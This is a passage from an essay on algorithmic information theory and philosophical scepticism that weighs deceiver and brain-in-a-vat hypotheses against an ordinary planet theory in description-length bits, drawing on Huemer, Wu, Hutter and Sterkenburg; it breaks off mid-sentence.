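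The unspecific deception is therefore never the best available hypothesis, because it uses an extra 50 bits to describe a deceiver who doesn't make any record more probable.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Robert Heinlein's remark that the simplest explanation of anything is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." If you are sending a friend a message describing the sequence 0101010101, blaming a witch for it makes the message longer, because you still have to describe the sequence she produced.

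### A deceiver with half a plan

The sceptic can give the deceiver part of a plan. Suppose a 300-bit program describes a deceiver who moves his light roughly as a planet would and leaves the finer details to the tape, and suppose this plan gives each bit recorded in the notebook a probability of 0.9. Each recorded bit then requires −log2(0.9), or about 0.152 bits, and 10,000 of them require about 1,520. Adding the program brings the total to about 1,820 bits.

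Fair coin flips can produce a probability of 0.9 if the program reads the tape as a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The program shows the bit it favours if the fraction falls in the lowest nine-tenths of that range, and the other bit if it doesn't. It then divides the part containing the fraction by the same rule to choose the next bit, and so on. After 10,000 favoured bits, the tapes that still agree with the notebook occupy 0.9^10,000 of the original range, or about 2^-1,520. So about 1,520 coin flips have to land a particular way. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) similarly describes physical laws as a code that uses few bits for probable next states and many for improbable ones.

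Including the plan helps the sceptic, because it adds 240 bits to the program but reduces the lost likelihood by 8,480 bits. In general, an extra bit of plan is worth including if it reduces the lost likelihood by more than one bit. But the half-specific deception still needs 1,320 more bits in total than the planet, and the planet overtakes it once the notebook reaches about 1,300 bits.

The figure of 0.9 is also generous, since it assumes that the plan gives the right value of every bit that probability. If the plan gave the right value a probability of only 0.1 for one bit in ten, those 1,000 bits would take 3.32 bits each to encode and the other 9,000 would take 0.152 each. The random bits would then take about 4,690 bits, bringing the total to 4,990.

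The deceiver still adds nothing to the predictions. If 60 of the program's 300 bits describe him, the other 240 are a rough law of planetary motion, and using that law alone takes 1,760 bits in total, including the random bits. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the sceptic's argument about a witch, objecting that she would surely produce 01010101 more readily than 00011011. The reply was that the message would then contain an accusation, a program and some coded data, and that the accusation could be left out.

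If the sceptic keeps improving the plan, the best known version to end up with is the ordinary program. Adding another 260 bits would turn the half-specific deception into the parasitic one, for a total of 560 bits, and remove all 1,520 bits of lost likelihood.

### Noise that neither side predicts

The example has so far assumed that the planet program predicts the notebook exactly, but no real theory does that. Turbulent air moves the image in the telescope, and the astronomer misjudges the last digit of a reading. Suppose the notebook contains a further 2,000 bits that no known law predicts. The planet program assigns each of them a probability of 1/2, which adds 2,000 bits and brings the total description length to 2,500 bits.

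The deceiver's 60 is only the length of his program. His tape also has to match the noise, so comparing the 60 with this 2,500 doesn't show that the planet is an extravagant hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Program | Random bits | Total | Total with 2,000 bits of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 500 | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Parasitic deception | 560 | 0 | 560 | 2,560 |
| Half-specific deception | 300 | 1,520 | 1,820 | 3,820 |
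| Pure noise | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 12,010 |
| Unspecific deception | 60 | 10,000 | 10,060 | 12,060 |

Every total rises by 2,000, so every difference stays the same. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses this to compare theories that explain only part of what we observe. He adds to each theory a table of the bits it fails to predict, then notes that we can leave out the bits that none of them predicts, since they add the same amount to each.

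Schmidhuber suggests that a short algorithm could be producing what physicists take for randomness. Either hypothesis can include such an algorithm, so it doesn't favour a simulation, even though computers commonly generate their random numbers by a fixed rule. Suppose that a 150-bit generator produces all 2,000 bits. A deception that includes the generator is 710 bits long, far shorter than the 2,500 bits of a planet program without it. But a planet program that also includes the generator is 650 bits long, 60 fewer than the deception. Finding the generator would therefore be a discovery about the noise, and wouldn't make the deception the simpler hypothesis.

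### Quantum coin flips under the universal prior

All this assumes that a fair coin is a simple hypothesis under the universal prior. The online post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* argues that it isn't. The Born rule of quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of measurement results, and in a suitable experiment each result is a fair coin flip, independent of earlier ones. Suppose an observer has seen a million such flips with no pattern in them. Any program that outputs them must already encode the million irregular bits. Adding a thousand heads takes only a few more bits, while adding a thousand irregular results takes about a thousand more. The post therefore argues that the universal prior makes a run of heads more probable than an irregular sequence, and that the combined weight of the first hundred or so simple programs should exceed that of everything else.

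The first half of this is correct. After a million flips, the 10-bit noise program has used 1,000,010 bits. Another program might copy the tape for a million flips and then print only heads. If it is 50 bits long, including up to 20 bits to state when the switch happens, it has used 1,000,050 bits and is 2^40 times less probable than the noise program. If it is right, the next thousand flips are certain to be heads. The universal prior therefore gives a thousand heads a probability of at least about 2^-40, whereas the Born rule gives it 2^-1,000. Under the universal prior, the run of heads is also far more probable than any one irregular sequence of the same length.

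The second half is wrong, because the noise program covers all the irregular sequences at once, so they don't each need a simple program of their own. It divides its probability equally among all 2^1,000 continuations. A hundred switching programs as probable as the one above would together have about one chance in ten billion against it. The observer should therefore expect an irregular sequence, but not any particular one.

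A related post, *Born rule or universal prior?*, carries a note from its author saying that it is mistaken and crediting a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, with the explanation. The author later traced the error to picturing the prior as a mixture of deterministic programs that each print an infinite string. No such program can generate fair coin flips, since a finite program can't contain an endless random list, but a program that keeps reading random bits from its input tape can.

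The first post also concedes that the Born rule is in the mixture, so the universal prior can do worse than the rule by at most a constant factor. It then says that experiments ought to detect this factor. But the factor is tiny, and it is a property of the predictor, not the coin. By Sterkenburg's bound on the mixture's cumulative loss, a fair-coin hypothesis with a starting weight of 2^-10 can outpredict the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, even after a million flips. Sterkenburg also gives a convergence theorem, which implies that if the coin is fair, the mixture's predictions approach 1/2 with probability 1.

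A universe with real chance in it therefore has a short description. A hypothesis in which a deceiver picks each result to look random takes 50 more bits to describe than the coin hypothesis and makes no additional predictions.

### A program that prints everything

The sceptic can also replace the tape, which produces the notebook only by luck, with a program that prints every possible notebook. In Hutter's example, the program writes the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) and joins them into one endless string. Every finite string of 0s and 1s appears somewhere in it, including a complete digital record of our universe, if the universe has one. The program might take 30 bits. The corresponding deception is a demon who stages every possible show, each for a different audience. Some audience is certain to see Jupiter exactly where the astronomer saw it, so the sceptic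 may claim a likelihood of 1.

But the astronomer knows that this notebook is the one on the desk, not just that somebody somewhere has it. To output the notebook, the program must specify where in the endless string it starts. The record 1101 is the number thirteen in binary, and it is the thirteenth number in the list, so its address is also 1101. Some records also appear earlier, across the joins between numbers, as 1101 does at the very beginning, where 1, 10 and 11 meet. Short addresses are scarce, though, so fewer than one record in a thousand can have an address more than ten bits shorter than the record itself. A typical 10,000-bit record therefore takes about 10,000 bits to find, plus the 30 bits for the string.

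The demon's audiences lead to the same result. If there is one audience for each possible notebook and the astronomer is equally likely to be in any of them, the chance of being in the right one is 2^-10,000.

The astronomer's notebook is not typical, since the planet program compresses it to 500 bits. One could therefore compute its address from the law of gravity and look it up, but this takes the 500-bit program, the 30-bit all-strings program and some instructions to connect them. No lookup can take fewer bits in total than the shortest program for the notebook, because the all-strings program and its lookup instructions together form a program that outputs the notebook.

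Schmidhuber proposes a more interesting program, which runs all other programs. It gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on, so every step of every program is eventually run. Every computable universe therefore appears somewhere in the output. Schmidhuber's heading for this idea is "All universes are cheaper than just one". A program for a single universe with irregular noise has to list that noise, but a program for all universes doesn't, because it generates every possible noise.

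The claim is true of the whole collection, but it doesn't shorten the description of any one observer's data. Hutter shows that finding our universe in the collection requires specifying the program that generates it, so the total is a constant number of bits more than an ordinary theory. If running everything takes 40 bits, the description of the planet grows from 500 bits to 540. If our universe contains 2,000 bits of noise, those bits are still needed to specify which of the many similar universes is ours. Hutter concludes that we should judge a theory by its own length plus the length of the instructions that extract the observer's data from it. Without those instructions, he calls the endless string a theory of nothing, because it contains every possible continuation of the notebook and can't be used to predict which comes next.

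### What a brain in a vat should expect to see

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, applies the random-bits objection to the brain in a vat without counting any bits. He argues that the vat hypothesis predicts almost nothing, and not our experiences as sceptics usually say, if it is only the claim that scientists with a computer are giving a brain some experiences or other. This is because the computer could equally produce an ordinary life or a meaningless series of flashes.

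To show how rare orderly experiences are among the possible ones, Huemer had a computer make 200 images by giving a random colour to every point in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. All of them look like the same static, and he has no doubt that a person could watch for a lifetime without seeing anything else. Choosing among 16.7 million colours takes 24 bits per point, so each image used 24 million random bits. The example matches the unspecific deception, except that the random bits fill a screen instead of a notebook.

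The sceptic can answer that an equally broad version of the ordinary hypothesis does no better. The bare claim that our senses reliably show us a real world doesn't predict that we are on Earth rather than Mars, or that we are people rather than octopuses. Huemer agrees that neither hypothesis predicts such details, or the yellowish tablecloth in front of him, so he considers only general features of our experience, such as that we seem to see lasting objects and never notice a programming error. Hutter's rule about unpredicted bits justifies leaving out the tablecloth, because it adds the same number of bits to both hypotheses.

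A real world could be chaotic, so Huemer allows the ordinary hypothesis to include the assumption that there are lasting objects that obey stable laws. The vat hypothesis must include this assumption too, since the brain, the vat and the computer are lasting objects. But the assumption explains orderly experience only if the experiences are of those objects. A law of gravity in the scientists' world does not reduce the number of bits needed for the notebook if the tape determines what the brain sees.

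Huemer also applies the argument to planets. He imagines a philosopher who responds to Newton's theory by suggesting that God moves the planets directly and chooses paths that fit Kepler's laws of planetary motion. If God might have chosen any paths, only a tiny fraction of the possibilities fit Kepler's laws. If the hypothesis instead says that God prefers Kepler's laws, it has to include those laws.

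### Deceivers who want to imitate a normal world

If we add to the vat hypothesis that the scientists intend to imitate a normal world, we should expect orderly experiences. Huemer replies that this is only one of many possible purposes. The scientists might instead want to give the brain pleasure, a sensation of purple, or something funnier or more artistic than an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century. Their equipment would also have to run without noticeable delays or failures, and their programming would have to be almost free of errors. Adding all this to the hypothesis raises its likelihood, but according to Huemer it lowers the prior to match.

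Whether the two changes match depends on what one adds to the hypothesis. Huemer considers three versions. The first stipulates that the brain has coherent experiences. Here the changes match exactly, since the new prior is the old one multiplied by the probability of coherent experiences. The second version, the scripted deception, lists the experiences, which adds at least 10,000 bits to the program to remove 10,000 bits of improbability. The third specifies the scientists' intentions and abilities, which adds far fewer bits. Suppose that the purpose, the equipment and the programming skill are each one possibility in a thousand. Each then adds about 10 bits, and the total of about 30 could be half of the 60 bits already allowed for the deceiver.

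A program that includes an intention to imitate a normal world must also specify the world to imitate. For the notebook, the 500-bit planet program does this, which brings the total to 560 bits. The repair has removed 9,500 of the 10,060 bits, so it lowers the prior by a far smaller factor than it raises the likelihood. Huemer doesn't attempt a numerical estimate for the scientists' characteristics, so his paper doesn't show this difference.

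Huemer's own method supports the same conclusion. He treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour one, but admits that the result can depend on how one divides them. Suppose a trip of 100 miles took between one and two hours. The chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally probable, and 2/3 if all speeds are. Huemer uses the speeds, because the speed explains the duration. For the same reason, he thinks we should spread our probability over the possible scientists rather than the possible experiences. The universal prior is similar in that its coin flips fill the input tape rather than the output.

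Once we spread probability over the deceivers, the static on Huemer's screen no longer represents what a deceiver would probably show. The unspecific deceiver contributes 2^-10,060 to the probability of the notebook, and the imitator contributes 2^-560. So if a deceiver produced the notebook, he is almost certainly one who imitates a planet. Huemer's argument is decisive against deceivers who might have shown us anything, but a sceptic loses little by giving those up.

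The sceptic has to accept some risk in return, because a specific motive can turn out to be wrong. The hypothesis that scientists want to give the brain pleasure may be short, but every toothache is evidence against it. Huemer says that if somebody proposed a hidden mechanism that could produce only experiences like ours, we would treat the proposal as a new scientific theory, like that of Copernicus, rather than a sceptical one.

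The parasitic deception makes predictions as specific as any theory could, but only because it runs the ordinary planet program and shows the result. Penalizing hypotheses for the random bits they need does not put it at a disadvantage to the planet program, because it needs random bits only where that program does.

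## Measuring the penalty that remains

The parasitic deceiver hypothesis now differs from the planet hypothesis only by the wrapper, and the 60 bits we gave the wrapper were an illustration. If it took 5 bits, the odds against the deceiver would be only 32 to 1, and if it took 600, we could ignore the deceiver. We can't look up the true length, but we can argue for an upper bound.

### A ceiling for any deception a person can think of

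Gabriel Wu's essay *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios* compares the ordinary universe with one belonging to Beatriz, a three-eyed goddess with 17 horns and an 18-digit favourite number. She sends the dead to a field of red dandelions, and the number of dandelions depends on how many Cheetos each person ate. Each detail seems to make the hypothesis longer. Wu imagines replacing the favourite number with the digits typed by mashing a number pad for an hour. At five digits a second, that is 18,000 digits, and listing them in a program would take about 60,000 bits.

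Wu argues that about 200 extra bits are enough. The shortest program that outputs the ordinary universe can be changed to store the universe's whole history instead of printing it. That history includes a person thinking of Beatriz and her number, so the program needs only a pointer to that person at that moment to copy the scenario from the person's brain. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so specifying the right second takes about 60 bits. Specifying the Sun among perhaps 10^24 stars takes 80 bits, and specifying one human being among about 10^10 takes 35. Wu rounds the total of 175 bits up to 200 because the estimates are rough. The program doesn't need a list of the 18,000 digits, because it already computes them when it computes the movements of the typist's fingers.

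The proof doesn't imply that a scenario becomes simple because somebody thinks of it. The blog post *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* makes a similar point about Feigenbaum's constant, a number from the mathematics of chaos. Its complexity did not drop when Feigenbaum defined it, any more than a number becomes composite when someone first writes it down. If a short program computes all of history, typing Beatriz's number only reveals that it already had a short description.

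Wu converts bits to probabilities with an unusual prior. All the universes of complexity n together have a probability of 2^-n, and since there may be 2^n of them, each gets 2^-2n. The 200 extra bits therefore lower the probability by a factor of 2^400, compared with 2^200, or about 10^60, under the universal prior.

Wu's version counts every bit twice to keep the total probability from exceeding 1, but other methods do this with fewer extra bits. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) describes a code that marks where a string ends by stating its length first. For a 1,000-bit program, this adds 21 bits, whereas Wu's prior in effect adds 1,000.

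Wu doubts that a probability of 2^-400 should affect anyone's everyday actions, and 2^-200 is also far too small to matter there. The bound is interesting because it covers every scenario, however elaborate. It is a maximum, so specifying a simple deceiver might take only 60 bits.

### From a thought to a program

The last step of the proof is the weakest. The program copies a pattern of nerve activity from the brain, or at best an English sentence, so it needs a rule for reading thoughts and another for building a universe from them. It also has to recognize stars and people before it can count them. Rounding 175 up to 200 leaves 25 bits for all of this, about the size of three letters of computer text.

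We could give a position instead of defining stars and people. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so it takes 268 bits to pick out one cubic metre and another 60 to pick out one second of its history. The program therefore needs 328 bits to specify the position before it reads anything.

Some thoughts don't correspond to any program. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff discuss Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words" seems to define that integer in ten words. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who founded algorithmic information theory, avoided the paradox by considering only descriptions that a computer can carry out.

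We can construct a similar counterexample to Wu's bound. You can think of "the simplest universe that fits your observations and takes at least 1,000 bits more than the ordinary one." Because you have thought of it, Wu's argument implies that it takes at most 200 bits more, which contradicts its definition. The argument fails here because the phrase gives no method for finding such a universe, and no procedure computes K(x) for every x. "An omnipotent goddess" may be a phrase of this kind too, since it doesn't specify how to compute what she does.

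The bound is safer if somebody has written the scenario as a working program and saved it on a disk. The longer program then needs a pointer to the disk and a rule for reading its magnetic spots as bits. A few hundred bits seems a fair guess for the two together. A demon who only relays another program's output is easy to write as a program, so the bound applies to him.

### Quantum branches and uncomputable worlds

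In a footnote, Wu mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion that the universe might take fewer than 1,000 bits to describe, and notes that this figure covers all the quantum branches, not just ours. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch, so a program that computes every branch computes typists who hit every possible sequence of keys. If the 18,000 digits depended on chance, specifying the branch that contains them would take about 60,000 bits. Wu doesn't try to resolve this difficulty.

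Whether this matters depends on who is weighing the hypotheses. The typist has seen the digits, so for the typist the ordinary hypothesis also needs 60,000 bits to account for them, and the difference between the two totals stays the same. A friend in another room hasn't seen them, so for the friend only the hypothesis that Beatriz has this exact favourite number needs those bits. The bound therefore applies only to scenarios that appear in the observer's own record.

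The scenario must also keep our history and add to it, as the Beatriz scenario does. If it replaced our history with a different one, its program would have to find the right branch of the ordinary universe to read the scenario, and then match all the noise in the observer's record again in the new universe.

Wu also assumes that a program can compute the ordinary universe. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sees little reason to believe this. Computability is an idea about what we can calculate, and decades of debate have not shown that it limits what nature can do. If nature does something that no program can reproduce, Wu has no program to modify. But the argument doesn't need a perfectly computable universe, because a program that approximated nature well enough to get the finite record and the thinker right would serve the same purpose.

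### The total weight of all deceivers

The claim that somebody is deceiving me would be true under many different programs, and its probability is the sum of their weights. The length of the sentence stating the claim is irrelevant, as it was for the claim that things are as if there were a planet. For example, denying that Beatriz exists and has a particular 18,000-digit favourite number requires stating the whole number, yet the denial is almost certainly true.

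A hypothesis understood as a set of worlds therefore has no single description length. Its probability is at least the weight of any one program that makes it true. The 60-bit wrapper shows only that deception is at least 2^-60 times as probable as the planet, and other possible deceivers make deception more probable than that one program does.

The usual limit on such sums is the one that applies to the universal prior itself, known as Kraft's inequality. If no program in a set is the beginning of another, their weights add up to at most 1. Suppose each parasitic deception consists of a wrapper w followed by the planet's 500-bit program. Their total weight is

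$$\sum_w 2^{-(\ell(w)+500)} = 2^{-500}\sum_w 2^{-\ell(w)} \le 2^{-500}$$

The combined probability of these deceptions can't exceed that of the planet hypothesis, but the inequality allows it to come close. The odds of being deceived could then be nearly even.

Limiting the number of programs gives a similar result. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, note that a string can have only a limited number of programs within d bits of its shortest one, and that this limit depends on d and the machine but not on the string. Suppose 2^m programs of 560 bits print the astronomer's notebook. At most 2^(560−m) strings can have that many programs, so we could identify the notebook by its place in a list of them, using about 560 − m bits. If the shortest description takes 500 bits, m can't be much more than 60. But 2^60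 programs of 560 bits have a total weight of 2^-500, the same as the planet's.

Bauwens and colleagues also describe a specially designed machine, which they credit to J. Miller, on which every string has exactly one program of each length from some minimum upward. If the shortest program has L bits, the longer ones have a total weight of 2^-(L+1) + 2^-(L+2) + … = 2^-L, which equals the weight of the shortest program.

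Most longer programs presumably don't describe deceivers. Some just contain idle instructions, but we can add the same instructions to the planet's program as to the demon's, so these variants increase both weights by the same factor. To reduce the odds against deception from 2^60 to a million to one, we would need about 2^40 different deceivers with 60-bit wrappers. One in every million 60-bit strings would have to describe a working deceiver, which seems a lot.

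Deceivers with longer wrappers also add to the total weight. If each extra bit multiplied the number of possible deceivers by 1.9, all of them together would weigh 20 times as much as those with the shortest wrappers. Starting from a single 60-bit wrapper, this would reduce the gap to about 56 bits. If the number doubled with each bit, a thousand successive lengths would reduce the gap to about 50 bits. Nobody knows the real growth rate, so the 60-bit estimate could be too high even if we have measured the simplest deceiver correctly.

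### A machine with an instruction for demons

The length of the wrapper also depends on the universal machine. We can call the machine we have been using U and build another, V. If the first bit of a program is 1, V runs the rest as U would, but has a demon show the observer the output. If the program starts with sixty 0s, V runs the rest as U would, with no demon. V can still run every program that U can, so it is also universal. On V, the demon takes 501 bits and the planet takes 560, so the odds favour the demon by 2^59 to 1, whereas on U they favour the planet by 2^60 to 1.

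The standard response to this kind of problem is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin discovered independently. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that for every string x

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

In the proof, a program that makes U simulate V is placed in front of the shortest program for x on V. The combined program prints x on U, and the length of the added part is a constant that doesn't depend on x. The same argument works with U and V swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as an example and notes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

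This helps against the scripted deception, whose disadvantage grows with the record and eventually exceeds any constant. The parasitic deception's disadvantage doesn't grow, so a long record doesn't help. *LT^2C^2* (2013) describes a similar situation for short sequences, where the choice of machine is a fundamental problem because any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. As Sterkenburg explains in a 2026 chapter, the complexities per bit converge if we first fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, but if we first fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference between the complexities "can be literally anything".

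The theorem also concerns only the length of the shortest program for x, not what that program does internally. The notebook's shortest program is 500 bits on U and 501 on V, but the one on U describes a planet and the one on V describes a demon.

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine without some arbitrariness. In a 1965 passage quoted by Bauwens and colleagues and by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, he expected reasonable machines to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. By that standard, the scripted deception's disadvantage of 9,590 bits is fairly secure, but the parasitic deception's 60 bits and Wu's 200 are not.

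Stricter requirements on the machine have not solved the problem. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's shortest programs never exceed any other machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff required that it could imitate any other machine when given a suitable prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both requirements allow exactly the same complexity functions, at least for the basic version of Kolmogorov complexity. Choosing the machine that takes the fewest bits to simulate itself doesn't help either, because a designer can give any machine a one-bit instruction for that. Sterkenburg also cites Müller, who tried in 2010 to find a version of the prior that doesn't depend on the machine. Müller concluded that neither his approach nor any similar one could remove the dependence completely.

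### Whether more data would settle the matter

Defenders of the universal prior often reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls a machine "gruesome" if it makes odd patterns simple, such as a string of 0s that changes to 1s after the tenth digit. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's "grue", a made-up colour that applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Users of a natural machine and a gruesome one may disagree about the eleventh digit. But each prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so their predictions will almost certainly converge, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

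Convergence can't help with the parasitic demon, because users of U and V never disagree about predictions in the first place. Every program for U appears twice on V, once with a demon and once without, so

$$M_V(x) = \left(2^{-1} + 2^{-60}\right) M_U(x)$$

The factor in brackets is the same for every record and cancels out when we calculate the probability of the next bit. The two users agree every night about where Jupiter will appear, but their odds on the demon differ by a factor of 2^119, and no observation can reduce the difference.

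Even where hypotheses make different predictions, Neth finds that this reply conflicts with another one. Nobody can compute a universal prior, so defenders suggest approximating it, for example by ending the search for short programs after a fixed time. But Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable prior, there is a computable sequence that the prior never predicts better than a coin flip would. The procedure for constructing it is to compute which bit the prior makes more likely to come next, write down the other one, and repeat. The prior therefore gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. For a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, the procedure can produce an endless string of 0s, which a different prior might predict with certainty.

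Two approximations with different blind spots may not converge. According to a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that Neth cites, there can even be a positive probability that the same evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement. Defenders can therefore rely on convergence or on computable approximations, but not both.

Neth considers the objection that approximations are only tools for estimating one's real probabilities, which are uncomputable but do converge. Neth replies that, plausibly, a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. A defender of the uncomputable prior could still treat it as a standard for judging beliefs instead of a description of anyone's actual beliefs, but would then have to say which machine defines the standard.

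### Whether reliability justifies a preference for simplicity

Sterkenburg (2016) argues that it is circular to use Solomonoff's convergence proof to show that a preference for short programs leads to the truth. Solomonoff proved that the predictions of universal predictors, which prefer simple continuations of the data, converge to the correct probabilities. But universal predictors are mixtures of hypotheses that a program can approximate, as Wood and colleagues proved, and Solomonoff's proof assumes that one of these hypotheses is true. The proof therefore shows only that predictors that make this assumption succeed when it is true. Any Bayesian mixture of countably many hypotheses is reliable in this sense if one of its hypotheses is true, whether or not it prefers simplicity.

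A predictor that gives half of its total prior weight to a demon who copies Jupiter's orbit still converges. If the notebook does follow the orbit, this predictor may even learn faster, because its total loss is at most 1 bit, while the bound for a predictor that gives the orbit a weight of 2^-500 is 500 bits. The proof of reliability therefore provides no reason to penalize the demon by even one bit.

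The 2016 paper suggests a more modest defence. Even if nature is not computable, any prediction method people can design presumably must be, and a universal predictor would eventually do as well as any such method. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that there can be no universal prediction method. It proves that no program can approach a universal predictor's predictions steadily from below, so the predictor is not among the methods people could use.

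Solomonoff called the universal prior a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. Sterkenburg answers that every computable method approximates the universal prior of some machine, if we choose the machine and the computational limits to suit that method. The advice to approximate a universal prior therefore doesn't rule out any method, even one that starts with a strong belief in demons.

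One part of the preference for simplicity doesn't depend on the machine. Because there are infinitely many programs, any prior has to give very long ones very low probabilities, just as the probabilities of Huemer's levels of deception eventually have to fall. But a prior can still favour a particular 560-bit program over a particular 500-bit one.

Sterkenburg recounts that Solomonoff long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw, but later stopped looking for an objective machine and accepted the choice as a subjective part of one's prior information. On this view, someone who uses a machine like U already believes that demons are not among the basic ingredients of the world, and the 60 bits express that belief.

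This won't persuade a sceptic who prefers V, but the sceptic's choice needs a defence too. Ordinary programming languages have short instructions for adding and copying because these are useful for almost every task. The demon instruction in V has no use except to shorten one hypothesis, and V's designer could just as easily have included an instruction for Beatriz.

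## Testing for a deception that has not yet shown itself

A delayed deception matches the ordinary hypothesis up to a certain time and departs from it afterwards. An example is a demon who copies Jupiter's orbit for a while and then, on some night, shows the astronomer something that gravity doesn't predict. He is easier to test than a demon who copies the orbit forever, because no observation counts against a demon who never departs from it.

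Its program contains the 500-bit planet program and the 60-bit deceiver. It also needs the number t and an instruction to show an empty sky from night t onwards. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the total length is

$$500 + 60 + 20 + K(t) = 580 + K(t)$$

Each observation before night t is equally probable under this program and the planet program, so the odds against the deception stay at 2^(80+K(t)) to 1. If Jupiter appears as usual on night t, the probability of this particular deception drops to zero.

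K(t) depends on how regular t is as well as on its size. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives an upper bound on K(n) of log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n, plus a constant. The first term covers the digits of n, and the second covers marking where they end. An arbitrary number close to 2^40 therefore takes about 51 bits. The number 2^40 itself takes far fewer, because a program can store 40 in about 10 bits and the instruction to raise 2 to that power in perhaps 5. Describing a demon who will stop on night 2^40, some three billion years from now, takes 595 bits, while describing one who will stop on an unremarkable night at about that time takes 631. The first demon is therefore 2^36, or about 70 billion, times as probable as the second.

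Adding up all the possible dates doesn't help the sceptic much. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^-K(t) over every t is at most 1, so all the hypotheses in which a demon will one day show an empty sky together have at most 2^-80 of the weight of the planet hypothesis.

If Jupiter did vanish on night 2^40, that would refute the planet program, but it wouldn't show that a demon was responsible. A program in which the light goes out that night without a demon is 60 bits shorter than the demon program and fits the record equally well. The disappearance would favour a deceiver over a change in the law only if the deceiver hypothesis better predicted later observations.

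### Grue

Goodman's "grue" has the same structure as a delayed deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes a definition in which a fixed date t separates the green cases from the blue ones. Every green emerald examined before t is also grue, so the sample fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Goodman asked why we should expect the next emerald to be green.

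Whether a simplicity prior answers Goodman depends on the machine's basic instructions. If they include green and blue, the program for grue is the program for green with a switch and a date added. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue before t and green afterwards, would need a date to define "green", since green things are grue before t and bleen afterwards. On a machine that has grue and bleen as basic instructions, the grue program is shorter than the green one.

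Kelly's *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005) adds that the convention may come from how the laboratory records its data instead of from the machine. Suppose the instruments write 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. Emeralds that stay green then produce a record that changes from 0s to 1s at t, while emeralds that turn blue produce only 0s. The prior favours the unbroken string of 0s.

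A sceptic can choose a universal machine on which a break tomorrow has a short description, but no machine has short descriptions for breaks on every date. If the green program has a weight of 2^-L, fewer than 2^L dates can have a grue program with a greater weight, because the weights sum to at most 1. So on every universal machine, green is more probable than grue for all but finitely many dates.

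### The chance of a break tonight

Many programs predict a break at any given step, and Hutter works out how much probability the universal prior gives them in total. In the simplest case the record is a string of n 1s and the break is a 0:

$$M(0\mid 1^n) \overset{\times}{=} 2^{-K(n)}$$

The cross above the equals sign means that the two sides agree up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on n.

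Half of the proof turns each program that prints n 1s into a delayed program, by putting in front of it a short piece of code that runs it, stops it after n symbols and prints a 0. The new program is K(n) bits longer, plus a constant, so it has about 2^-K(n) of the original's weight. Every program for the record has such a counterpart, so the break gets at least that share of the probability. The other half relies on the fact that any program printing n 1s and then a 0 also specifies n, since we can run it and count the 1s. Such a program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of n, and Hutter extends this to a limit on the total weight of all such programs.

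For a more complicated record, the lower limit still holds but the upper one becomes 2^(2k−K(n)), again up to a constant factor, where k is the length of the record's shortest program. With a 500-bit planet program, K(n) would have to exceed 1,000 before the upper limit was informative, and that would require a longer record than any astronomer could make. The exact result is therefore useful only for very simple sequences.

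For most n, 2^-K(n) is at most 1/n, so confidence that the next symbol will be another 1 usually grows at least in proportion to the length of the record. Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a similar figure by assuming that every possible frequency of sunrises was equally likely in advance. His rule gives a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) that the sun will rise again after n sunrises. He believed the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it wouldn't rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

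The universal prior makes a break in the pattern more likely on days whose numbers have short descriptions. The number 2^20 takes about 14 bits to describe and a typical number of that size about 29, so a break on day 2^20 is some 30,000 times as probable as one on an ordinary day nearby. Hutter concedes that this looks odd and may encourage prophets, but says it is not completely absurd. People did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. We also rarely know when a sequence started, and averaging over the possible starting days smooths out the peaks in probability.

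The two methods also give different predictions for the distant future. After n sunrises, Laplace's rule gives k further sunrises a probability of (n+1)/(n+k+1). Even after 5,000 years of sunrises, the chance of another 5,000 years is only about one half, and the chance that the sun will always rise is zero however long the record. The universal prior gives the program that prints only 1s a positive weight from the start, so evidence can raise its probability towards 1.

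### A limit on the total error

A theorem of Solomonoff's limits how badly the universal prior can predict over an unlimited time. Suppose that a computable hypothesis μ gives the true probabilities, and that we predict with ξ, the mixture form of the universal prior. Then

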